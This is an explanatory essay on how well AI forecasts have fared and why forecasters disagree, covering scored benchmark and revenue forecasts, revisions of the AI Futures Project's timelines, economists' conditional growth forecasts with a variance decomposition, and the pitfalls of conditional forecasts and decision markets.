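The benchmark forecasts were very close, except for Cybench, but the revenue forecasts were much too low. The survey had supplied an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold in a year.

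The survey's forecasters did less well on whether questions, which were about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, with an average of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show that these forecasters were worse at whether questions, particularly because OpenAI's own decision settled each one. A fourth question, about persuasion, became void when OpenAI dropped the category.

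People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A year of results therefore gave almost no evidence about which group's timeline was more likely to be right.

### Five years of progress in a few weeks

LEAP's panelists forecast further ahead than the AI Digest's respondents and did much worse. In late 2025 they forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December. A reader of that post pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of only 15 problems. Each problem changes the score by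 almost seven points, so the comparison is imprecise, but the forecast for 2030 was still much too low.

AI also exceeded forecasts on FrontierMath. Murphy and colleagues report median forecasts for 2030 of 75% from experts and 50% from the public. Todd reports actual scores of 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so AI passed the experts' 2030 figure more than four years early.

These were forecasts of a quantity on a fixed date. The experts expected the scores to rise a long way, but in both cases they misjudged how fast. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and made the same mistake, offers two explanations. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would continue, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also been thinking about benchmark scores in the wrong units. If progress is steady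 on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big as one from 10% to 20%, but in percentage points it looks only as big as one from 10% to 12%.

Checking 2030 forecasts this early is a little unfair, because only the ones that were too low can have been proved wrong so far. The one-year questions don't have this problem, and their results were more mixed.

### Who came closest

In Todd's October 2026 comparison, the public and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than AI experts had. Leaders of AI companies had generally been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that someone who expected a leader's claim about the next six months to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

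In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium Prize problem and might do it within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. AI solved it after 20 months, two months past the end of his range, but the system was OpenAI's, not Google DeepMind's.

The leaders' larger claims have not yet been settled. Murphy and colleagues summarise them as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most LEAP experts rejected dates that early. Being a few months out about the next model also doesn't imply being only a few months out about superintelligence, because an error that triples a six-month forecast would turn a three-year forecast into nine years.

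Revenue again exceeded almost everyone's forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

Forecasts about the wider economy were much more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by this point, and Todd judges that there has been none. They deserve some credit, since many people were predicting upheaval, but a rule that always predicts "no change" would also have been right, and 18 months is a short time for an economy. Smaller effects slightly exceeded expectations. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

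### A date that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project, Lifland and Halstead's forecasting group, has repeatedly published its dates and explained each change. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland said the story's overall timeline was close to the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they started writing. Lifland's own date for a superhuman coder was later, 2030.

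By the start of 2026 their dates were later. They now forecast an "automated coder", a slightly weaker system that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that three months later these medians had moved earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030. This was partly because Kokotajlo had cut the estimated doubling time for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by a new Anthropic model, Kokotajlo had also reduced the estimated length of the tasks an automated coder would need to handle, from those that take a person three years to those that take one.

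In August the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* brought the dates slightly closer again. It also made the forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, which only some of the forecasters had already been assuming. At that time Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than the automated coder, would arrive before 2029. By 10 November the whole group thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

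Lifland and colleagues say the largest single cause was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance by November. They concluded that the model was wrong, rather than that something quite unlikely had happened. But METR's estimate was rough. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3 times, and a figure that low would remove much of the surprise.

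None of these dates can be scored yet, because none of the milestones has been reached. Revising a forecast isn't a mistake in itself. If an event hasn't happened, even a forecaster who learns nothing else should move the median later as time passes, and one who learns a lot may have to move it a long way. It would be more worrying if the revisions all went in one direction, since anyone could then have predicted the next one. Lifland's forecast moved about two years later and then moved earlier again. But Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half in three months, so nobody should have relied on it to distinguish 2028 from 2029.

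Meanwhile, the group's views on the whether question hardly changed. Its members argued about dates and largely assumed the technology would eventually arrive. Halstead was the most doubtful in August, giving a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, which leaves 20% for later or never.

### Forecasts that were too early

The group also grades *AI 2027* against events, which is useful because *AI 2027* is one of the few detailed forecasts that predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change that takes a year in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality. The group revised the figure to about 75% in July and to 70–90% in August.

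The percentage depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combine the measures. In the first grading, averaging within categories gave 58–66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They prefer the lower range.

A single pace also hides some large errors in both directions. In *AI 2027*, China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened. The August update calls the forecast that public attention to AI would rise the biggest predictive error, because the survey the group had chosen showed no increase. The AI Digest's forecasters made the same mistake. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

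Some much older predictions about AI were decades too early. Gordon and Helmer's panel, for example, gave 1990 as the date for a machine that excels at IQ tests. Looking only at recent benchmarks would give the impression that people always underestimate AI.

### Pace or possibility?

A forecaster who gives a low probability may think that progress will be slow, or that AI can't do the task at all. Answers for several deadlines help to separate the two. Mayland's probabilities for the Millennium Prize rise steeply, from 2% to 40% to 80%, as expected from someone who thinks AI will succeed but not immediately. Someone who doubts that AI can do it at all will give low probabilities for every deadline. A tenth of LEAP's experts gave 10% or less even for 2040, which is hard to explain by slow progress or the Clay Institute's award process alone.

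Their written reasons are consistent with this. Some low forecasters argued that solving the problems requires deep new concepts and that language models only apply known techniques. Several said that AI would need an entirely new architecture. Others argued from the pace of past progress, since people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years.

The people who thought existing methods couldn't do it seem to have been wrong. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) describes up to 10,000 AI agents working at once for about 88 hours. The Navier–Stokes work alone produced about 130 billion tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a short word). This looks like existing methods used at a very large scale, with a better model. The 60% majority view for 2040 was a milder error, since those experts thought AI would probably succeed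 but expected it too late.

OpenAI set its model to work on all six unsolved problems on 1 September, a week before announcing the proof. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. But the company evidently thought success likely enough to spend millions of dollars on computing, which can be reasonable even when the probability is small.

Short dismissals are harder to classify. Todd recalls that Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, forecast this kind of mathematical progress, and that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus could have meant "never" or "not for decades", and readers can't tell which without his probabilities for at least two deadlines.

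Most of the other results in this record are better explained by forecasters misjudging the pace of progress than by their believing something was impossible. A LEAP panellist could forecast 75% on FrontierMath for 2030 without believing that 94% was impossible. The olympiad forecasts and the AI Digest's risk ratings could fit either explanation, because the published probabilities cover only one date each. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against. This shortage is unavoidable for claims of impossibility, because a question about whether AI will ever do something can only resolve yes, so a tally of resolved questions will include only the sceptics who were wrong.

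## Do forecasters disagree about whether, about when, or about what follows?

Forecasters may disagree about whether an AI technology will arrive, when it will arrive, or what will follow if it does. It is hard to say which disagreement is largest, because the answers are in different units and there is no natural way to convert between them. "Whether" answers are probabilities, "when" answers are years, and forecasts of what follows can be anything from a chance of catastrophe to a rate of economic growth.

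### One disagreement on several scales

Suppose AI can now complete software tasks that take a person four hours, and two forecasters agree that this length will keep doubling. One expects it to double every four months and the other every six. Reaching tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, requires nine doublings (4 × 2⁹ = 2,048), so the first forecasts that AI will complete them in three years and the second in four and a half.

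The wait is d × log₂(target length / current length), where d is the doubling time. The forecasters disagree only about d, and their dates differ by two months for each remaining doubling. They are therefore two months apart on eight-hour tasks and 18 months apart on year-long ones.

Now suppose each forecaster gives the date for year-long tasks a bell curve centered on their median, with a standard deviation of 18 months. The table shows their probabilities for three deadlines, and the last column compares their odds, p / (1 − p).

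| Deadline | Doubling every four months | Doubling every six months | Difference in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year from now | 9% | 1% | 8 | 10 |
| 3 years from now | 50% | 16% | 34 | 5 |
| 8 years from now | 99.96% | 99.0% | 1 | 23 |

The two forecasters' largest disagreement in percentage points is about the three-year deadline, but their largest in odds is about the eight-year deadline, where both are practically certain. Researchers often use log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, to compare small probabilities, because 0.1% and 1% are less than one percentage point apart even though the second is ten times the first. But log-odds can make a trivial difference between two nearly certain forecasters look huge.

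As with the Millennium Prize forecasts, a distant deadline helps separate disagreement about when from disagreement about whether. If the slower forecaster also thought there was a 30% chance that AI would never manage year-long tasks, the two forecasts would still differ by about 30 percentage points, however distant the deadline.

Economic forecasts have the same problem of scale. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, point out that an economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in 20 years, while one growing at 2.5% takes 28. In their projections, the US economy is 25% larger in 2050 if growth rises to 3.5% than if it stays at 2.5%. The same disagreement can therefore be described as one percentage point of annual growth, eight years of doubling time, or a 25% difference in the size of the economy in 2050.

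### Human-level AI

LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave almost the same median answers about AGI, but medians don't show how much individual panelists differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives the experts' median as 2050, with 2039 and 2065 on either side. Those two years describe a typical expert's own uncertainty, not the range of opinion across the panel. The same three medians could come from a panel that agreed completely or from one that was badly split.

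ESPAI gives better evidence about the spread. In Adamczewski's pooled analysis, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. The range widened from 59 points to 75, but it should have narrowed if respondents had disagreed only about timing, by a few decades. A quarter of respondents gave 25% or less even for 2103, so they either doubted that full automation would ever happen or expected it to take a very long time. Some of the spread comes from pooling the questions about tasks and occupations.

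Doubts about whether something will happen are easier to see when a survey offers a "never" option. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 responses from about 550 people. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, if science continued without major disruption. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

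Only seven respondents (4.1%) ticked "never" when asked when there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI, and 28 (16.5%) did so for a 90% chance. Most therefore thought that human-level AI would very probably come. They disagreed much more about the date. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081 and the standard deviation was 153 years. A few people who chose very distant years must account for much of that spread.

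More respondents expressed doubt when the survey asked which research approaches might contribute to such an AI. About 30 people, or 17.8% of respondents, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", more than four times as many as ticked "never" for a 50% chance. Unless they skipped the later question, most of them gave a year for such an AI after saying that no method would help to build it.

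Doubt about whether machines will ever match human intelligence may have been more common in the past. Müller and Bostrom report a vote at a 2006 conference on the fiftieth anniversary of AI research. Of 123 answers, 41% were that machines would *never* simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% were that it would take more than 50 years. But simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a harder test than doing most professions, and the voters were different people, so the two results don't prove that opinion changed.

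Different definitions of AGI explain part of the disagreement about dates, but Sarma and colleagues argue that much of it remains among people who share a definition. People with similar training who work at the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

### P versus NP

Mathematicians can agree that something is true while disagreeing about when someone will prove it. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The complexity theorists Scott Aaronson and Lance Fortnow both think the answer is no (P ≠ NP). Aaronson put the probability at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Fortnow gave no number, but wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had strongly believed it for many years.

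On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-generated proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that researchers had long considered a warm-up for it. Aaronson wondered whether a proof of P ≠ NP would follow the next day, in a month or in a year, and concluded, "Who the hell knows?" OpenAI then proved a lower bound on the computation needed to multiply matrices. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson was shocked that AI could prove any result of this kind, because he had never expected that to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. A week later, Fortnow wrote that he still didn't expect to live to see a proof of P ≠ NP, "by man or machine".

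Fortnow's reason is that a proof must rule out every efficient algorithm, and nobody has a good way to do that. A month earlier, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow had given up predicting what AI would prove next, but thought that P versus NP needed new techniques that AI wouldn't find on its own. A reader objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months. If so, Fortnow would have to believe that human mathematicians couldn't solve the problem in centuries either. They therefore disagree about the date largely because they disagree about what AI can do.

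The autumn's results had little effect on Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP. It fell from 97% to 95% when AI refuted a stronger conjecture, then rose to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. But that proof made it seem possible that a proof of P ≠ NP would follow within weeks.

Neither of them gave a probability for a date, so we don't know exactly how far apart they are. Aaronson's remarks would fit a 10% chance of a proof in the next year, and someone who doesn't expect to live to see a proof might still give it a 20% chance. Recent experience is a reason not to be too sure of any date. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls thinking in January 2026 that a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another central problem in the field, was 10 to 20 years away, but it came in seven months. He had been wrong in the other direction in 2006, when he expected a proof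 by 2011. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a dinner where someone asked whether AI would need several more years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof was in the news the next morning.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom also asked people to assume that human-level AI will exist at some point, and to estimate how likely machines are to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of its arrival, and within 30 years. Both periods start when human-level AI arrives, so the answers should reflect only what people expect afterwards, not when they expect it to arrive.

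The table gives each group's median answers. The last column converts them into a median wait, so that both disagreements are in years.

| Group | 50% chance of human-level AI by | Superintelligence within 2 years of it | Within 30 years of it | Implied median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 23 years |
| Conferences on AGI | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 9 years |
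| Greek association of AI researchers | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 26 years |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 30 years |

The conversion assumes a constant hazard, which makes the median wait 30 × ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p), where p is the 30-year probability. This assumption fits the two-year answers quite well. For example, it implies a 14% chance within two years for respondents from the AGI conferences, whose median answer was 15%, and 4.5% for the most-cited authors, whose median answer was 5%.

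The groups' medians for human-level AI were at most 10 years apart, while their implied waits for superintelligence differed by up to 21 years. Measured in years, they disagreed more about what would follow human-level AI than about when it would come. The groups weren't representative, though. People who attend a conference on AGI probably take rapid progress more seriously than most, and 65% of them replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors.

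Individual answers also varied widely. The median probability of superintelligence within 30 years was 75% across all respondents, but the mean was 62% and the standard deviation was 35 points. It would have been 50 points if half the respondents had said 0% and the other half 100%.

The groups also disagreed about whether human-level AI would be good for humanity. The average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 24% among people from the AGI conferences and 18% among those from the philosophy conference, but 8% among the most-cited authors and 6% among the Greek researchers. A later adversarial collaboration on AI risk also studied such differences.

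### The economic effects of AI

Questions about AI's impact by a certain year usually mix the pace of progress with its effects. In LEAP's eighth wave, panelists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their impact on society. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be comparable to electricity (a "technology of the century"), 24% that it would be comparable to agriculture and 11% that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. Superforecasters' averages were within three percentage points of these. A panelist who expects less impact may think that AI will progress slowly or that even very capable AI will change little by 2040.

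Karger and colleagues designed a survey to separate these two opinions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and about 3% of invited experts completed it. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of all the economists they had invited.

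Participants considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030, similar to those in LEAP's first wave:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
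- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It completes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios described what AI *could* do, so participants had to judge how quickly businesses would adopt it. On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6% probability, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%.

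Participants then forecast the US economy, once taking everything into account and once under each scenario. The table gives the median forecasts for yearly growth.

| Group | 2025–29, unconditional | 2025–29, if progress is rapid | 2045–49, unconditional | 2045–49, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts (industry and policy) | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
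| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The unconditional forecasts are close to the 2.4% average of 2021–25. Economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that an ageing population and trade wars could offset gains from AI. Even assuming rapid progress, no group expected growth anywhere near the 30% a year that some writers have discussed.

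Economists expected rapid AI progress to have large effects by 2050. Their median forecast for the share of adults working or looking for work was 58.3%, or 55.0% if progress was rapid, down from 62.6% at the start of 2025. They expected the richest tenth of households to own 75% of wealth, or 80% if progress was rapid, up from 71.2% in 2023.

The survey also covered six possible US policies: retraining, more generous unemployment insurance, a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, a large federal programme to speed up AI, a tax on heavy users of electricity for AI, and a guaranteed job for any adult who wants one. Participants forecast each policy's effects on growth and employment, with and without rapid progress, and then said whether the government should adopt it. Economists expected the federal AI programme to raise growth the most, adding 0.2–0.3 percentage points a year by 2030,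 and the job guarantee to raise labour force participation the most, adding one or two points.

Only 13.7% of economists supported the job guarantee, compared with 57.1% of the public. Economists preferred retraining, which 71.8% of them supported. The two groups' forecasts for growth and participation differ too little to explain the gap in support for the job guarantee, so people with similar forecasts may still disagree about what governments should do.

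### Splitting the economists' disagreement

Asking economists to assume the same pace of AI progress did not bring their growth forecasts much closer together, which suggests that they don't disagree mainly about pace. The middle half of their unconditional forecasts for 2025–29 ran from 2.0% to 3.0%, a range of one point. The range narrowed to 0.7 points when they assumed slow progress and 0.8 points when they assumed moderate progress, but widened to 1.6 points when they assumed rapid progress.

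Karger and colleagues made the comparison more precise by splitting up the variance of the forecasts. This took four steps:

1. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts. They did this separately for the unconditional forecast and the one that assumed rapid progress.
2. They merged the slow and moderate scenarios, then worked out the mean and variance that each economist must expect in the merged scenario, given their other answers and their probability of rapid progress.
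3. They pooled all these distributions. Drawing an outcome from the pool means picking a scenario, then an economist, then an outcome from that economist's distribution for the scenario.
4. They divided the variance of the pool into four parts.

If Y is the outcome, R is the scenario and I is the economist, the formula is

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[Var(E[Y | R] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y | R] | I]).

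Here E is an average, Var is a variance and the vertical bar means "given". The table lists the four parts in the same order and gives each part's share of the total for two of the outcomes.

| Source of variance | Growth, 2025–29 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
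| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts is uncertainty that would remain even if they all agreed. Of the variance that comes from disagreement, 98% (16.1 / (16.1 + 0.3)) concerns the effects of AI and 2% concerns its pace.

With only two scenarios, the bottom row equals g² × Var(p), where p is an economist's probability of rapid progress and g is the gap between the average outcomes in the two scenarios. The published shares imply that g was about one percentage point of growth and that the standard deviation of p was about eight percentage points. Disagreement about pace therefore contributed a standard deviation of only about 1 × 0.08 = 0.08 percentage points to the growth forecasts, compared with 0.6 points for disagreement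 about effects.

Other evidence supports this. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability predicted only slightly higher growth than the rest. LEAP's experts answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026 and considered rapid progress more likely, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

### How far to trust the split

The result depends on people reading the scenarios the same way. If one economist imagines AI that barely qualifies as "rapid" and another imagines something far more capable, their forecasts will differ because they assume different capabilities, but the decomposition will attribute the difference to disagreement about AI's effects. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the problem is small. In the written explanations, people who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in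 cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

That defence works better for 2030 than for 2050. The scenarios stop in 2030, so anyone forecasting 2050 has to imagine another two decades of AI progress. Different assumptions about those decades also count as disagreement about effects. This may be one reason that share rises from 11.6% for 2030 to 39.7% for 2050 in the forecasts of labour force participation.

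Merging slow and moderate progress hides some disagreement about pace. The middle half of economists gave slow progress a probability between 16.8% and 60%, a much wider range than for rapid progress. But their median growth forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios were only 0.6 percentage points apart. By a rough calculation, separating the two scenarios would raise the share attributed to disagreement about pace from 0.3% to about 2%, still far less than the 14–15% left for disagreement about effects.

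Few economists had extreme views about rapid progress. The middle half put its probability between 6.7% and 20%, which keeps Var(p) small. The conclusion might have held even if the panel had been sharply divided. If half had said 5% and half 80%, with the same one-point gap between scenarios, disagreement about pace would have moved growth forecasts by about 0.38 points, less than the 0.6 points from disagreement about effects.

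The size of that gap matters more. If economists had expected rapid progress to add ten points to growth instead of one, their existing disagreement about pace would have moved forecasts by 0.8 points, though they might also have disagreed more about effects. Pace looks unimportant in this survey partly because most of the economists expected even very capable AI to have a modest effect on growth.

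Some answers were also incoherent. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, with a standard deviation of three points for growth in that scenario, but a standard deviation of only one point overall. The rapid scenario alone contributes at least 0.2 × 3² = 1.8 to the overall variance, but a standard deviation of one point implies a variance of 1, so the answers are inconsistent whatever the economist forecasts for the other scenarios. Between 11% and 21% of economists' distributions had this problem, depending on the question, and the researchers removed them.

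These failures are most likely among people who think rapid progress is fairly probable and its effects are very uncertain. Removing them could therefore hide disagreement about both pace and effects, so the direction of the bias is unclear. The bias would have to be very large to reverse a ratio of about 50 to 1.

### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion by comparing published forecasts. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists estimates of AI's effect on growth, such as an extra 1.5 percentage points a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Karger and colleagues quote him: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, people differ mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about how quickly businesses will adopt it or how well it can replace human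 work.

Some of the best-known disagreements fit this view. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years with Anton Korinek's scenarios, in which growth reaches 18% a year. Acemoglu's estimate covers the tasks AI can realistically take over in the near term, while Korinek describes an economy after AGI. Karger and colleagues accept that such results are partly compatible, because the economists agree about the mechanisms but apply them to very different kinds of AI.

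Both conclusions may be right, but about different people. Cunningham compared published forecasts with very different assumptions about AI, whereas Karger and colleagues surveyed a panel that mostly considered rapid progress unlikely and its effects modest. They say their sample may have missed the most extreme views in the AI industry. But the AI experts who took part are evidence against applying Cunningham's conclusion to everyone. The middle half of these experts gave rapid progress a 5% to 20% chance, much like the economists, yet the experts expected it to bring growth of 5.3% by 2045–49, compared with the economists' 3.5%.

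*Taking AGI Literally* (Cunningham, 2026) suggests another reason for caution about conditional forecasts, which is that forecasters may not have seriously considered the condition. Cunningham describes working on the economics of AI for two years without seriously asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can. Cunningham now thinks this might happen and that, if it did, "things would go bananas". Some economists who forecast 3.5% growth may not have fully imagined the rapid scenario either, though they had detailed descriptions and spent hours on the survey. Others may have imagined it and still expected slow adoption. A survey could help to distinguish these two groups by describing AI's abilities in 2050 as concretely as Karger and colleagues described them for 2030, and asking both economists and AI company leaders what growth would follow.

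## What can go wrong with a conditional forecast?

A conditional forecast can be correct and still mislead the person who asked for it, because the condition can have two meanings. "How likely is an AI disaster if governments sign a safety treaty?" can mean "if we learn that they signed" or "if we make them sign", and the two probabilities may be very different. Forecasting questions are nearly always scored on the first meaning, but a government deciding whether to sign needs to know what signing would do.

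### A helpful treaty that looks harmful

Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI is highly dangerous. If it is, the risk of a serious incident is 40% without a treaty and 20% with one. If it isn't, the risk is 2% without a treaty and 1% with one. The treaty halves the risk in either case. Governments have a fair idea of how dangerous AI is, so they sign 80% of the time when the danger is high and 10% when it is low. The table shows what happens in 1,000 imaginary worlds.

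| | Worlds | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| High danger, treaty | 240 | 48 |
| Low danger, treaty | 70 | 0.7 |
| High danger, no treaty | 60 | 24 |
| Low danger, no treaty | 630 | 12.6 |

If governments signed the treaty in all 1,000 worlds, there would be 67 incidents (6.7%), and if they never signed, there would be 134 (13.4%), so the treaty halves the risk. But the correct conditional forecasts are 16% with a treaty (48.7 incidents in 310 worlds) and 5% without one (36.6 incidents in 690 worlds), which makes it look as if the treaty triples the risk.

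An insurer that hears governments have signed the treaty should raise its estimate from the overall average of 8.5% to 16%, because the signing is evidence of danger. A minister deciding whether to sign should compare 6.7% with 13.4%. Statisticians write the insurer's probability as P(incident | treaty) and the minister's as P(incident | do(treaty)).

The conditional forecasts can mislead even if the treaty is a weaker signal of danger. If governments signed only 30% of the time when the danger was high, the forecasts would be 11.7% with a treaty and 11.5% without, so the treaty would look useless.

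Medicine has the same problem. The blogger Dynomight points out in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death slightly, if at all.

A conditional forecast can mislead when the outcome could cause the condition. For example, a fall in Tesla's share price might cause the board to fire Elon Musk, so a forecast of the price if he is fired could be low even if firing him would help. Asking about a firing next week and the share price in six months avoids this problem, because the later price can't cause the earlier firing. But this timing doesn't remove the effect of hidden information. In another of Dynomight's examples, people forecast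 the risk of nuclear war if the US president imposes a no-fly zone over Ukraine. They would have to consider both the danger of the zone itself and what else a president willing to impose one might do.

Forecasters could instead give separate answers for high and low danger and weight them by 30% and 70%, which gives the correct figures of 6.7% and 13.4%. This works only if they can identify everything that affects both the decision and the outcome, and if someone can later establish how high the danger was. People may still disagree about the danger from AI long after the treaty.

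### Decision markets

Some people want to use conditional forecasts to make decisions directly. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 40 cents suggests a chance of about 40%. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which have one such market for each option. The decision maker picks the option with the best forecast, and traders in the other markets get their money back. Hanson calls government by such markets "futarchy".

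A decision market refunds bets on options that aren't chosen, just as a conditional question is voided if its condition isn't met. Voiding gives forecasters an incentive to report what they believe if they can't influence the condition, but in a decision market their forecasts help determine whether the condition is met.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which an expert earns more by lying. A company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever seems more likely to make a profit. A prediction market pays experts for improving on the previous forecast. The current forecast is a 67% chance of profit for solar and 40% for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 33% chance.

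If the expert honestly lowers solar to 33%, the company chooses wind. The solar forecast is then void, and the expert earns nothing for leaving the wind forecast unchanged. But if the expert also claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar and nobody checks the claim about wind. The expert can then expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast, while the company has a 33% chance of a profit instead of 40%.

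Refunds can distort prices even if nobody lies. Suppose your best guess is that a bent coin has a 40% chance of landing heads. You should pay about 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 on heads. Now suppose a computer will scan the coin and cancel the bet unless the true chance is at least 50%. The contract is now worth at least 50 cents, because you get your money back if the coin's chance is lower. Dynomight argues that well-informed traders act like a weaker version of the scanner. If they will probably cancel your bet on a bad option by driving down its price, you can pay more than you think the option is worth.

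A conditional market can give the worse option a higher price when traders expect to learn more before the decision. Dynomight describes a market on two coins, in which the coin with the higher price will be flipped. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but traders who expect to learn which kind of coin B they have before the flip should pay nearly $1 for it, since they get a refund if it always lands tails.

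### The 2025 argument

Dynomight published this criticism in June 2025, but it wasn't new. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) had argued that these markets estimate the wrong kind of probability for decisions, and Hanson's slides *Conditional Markets* had listed "decision selection bias" as a potential problem.

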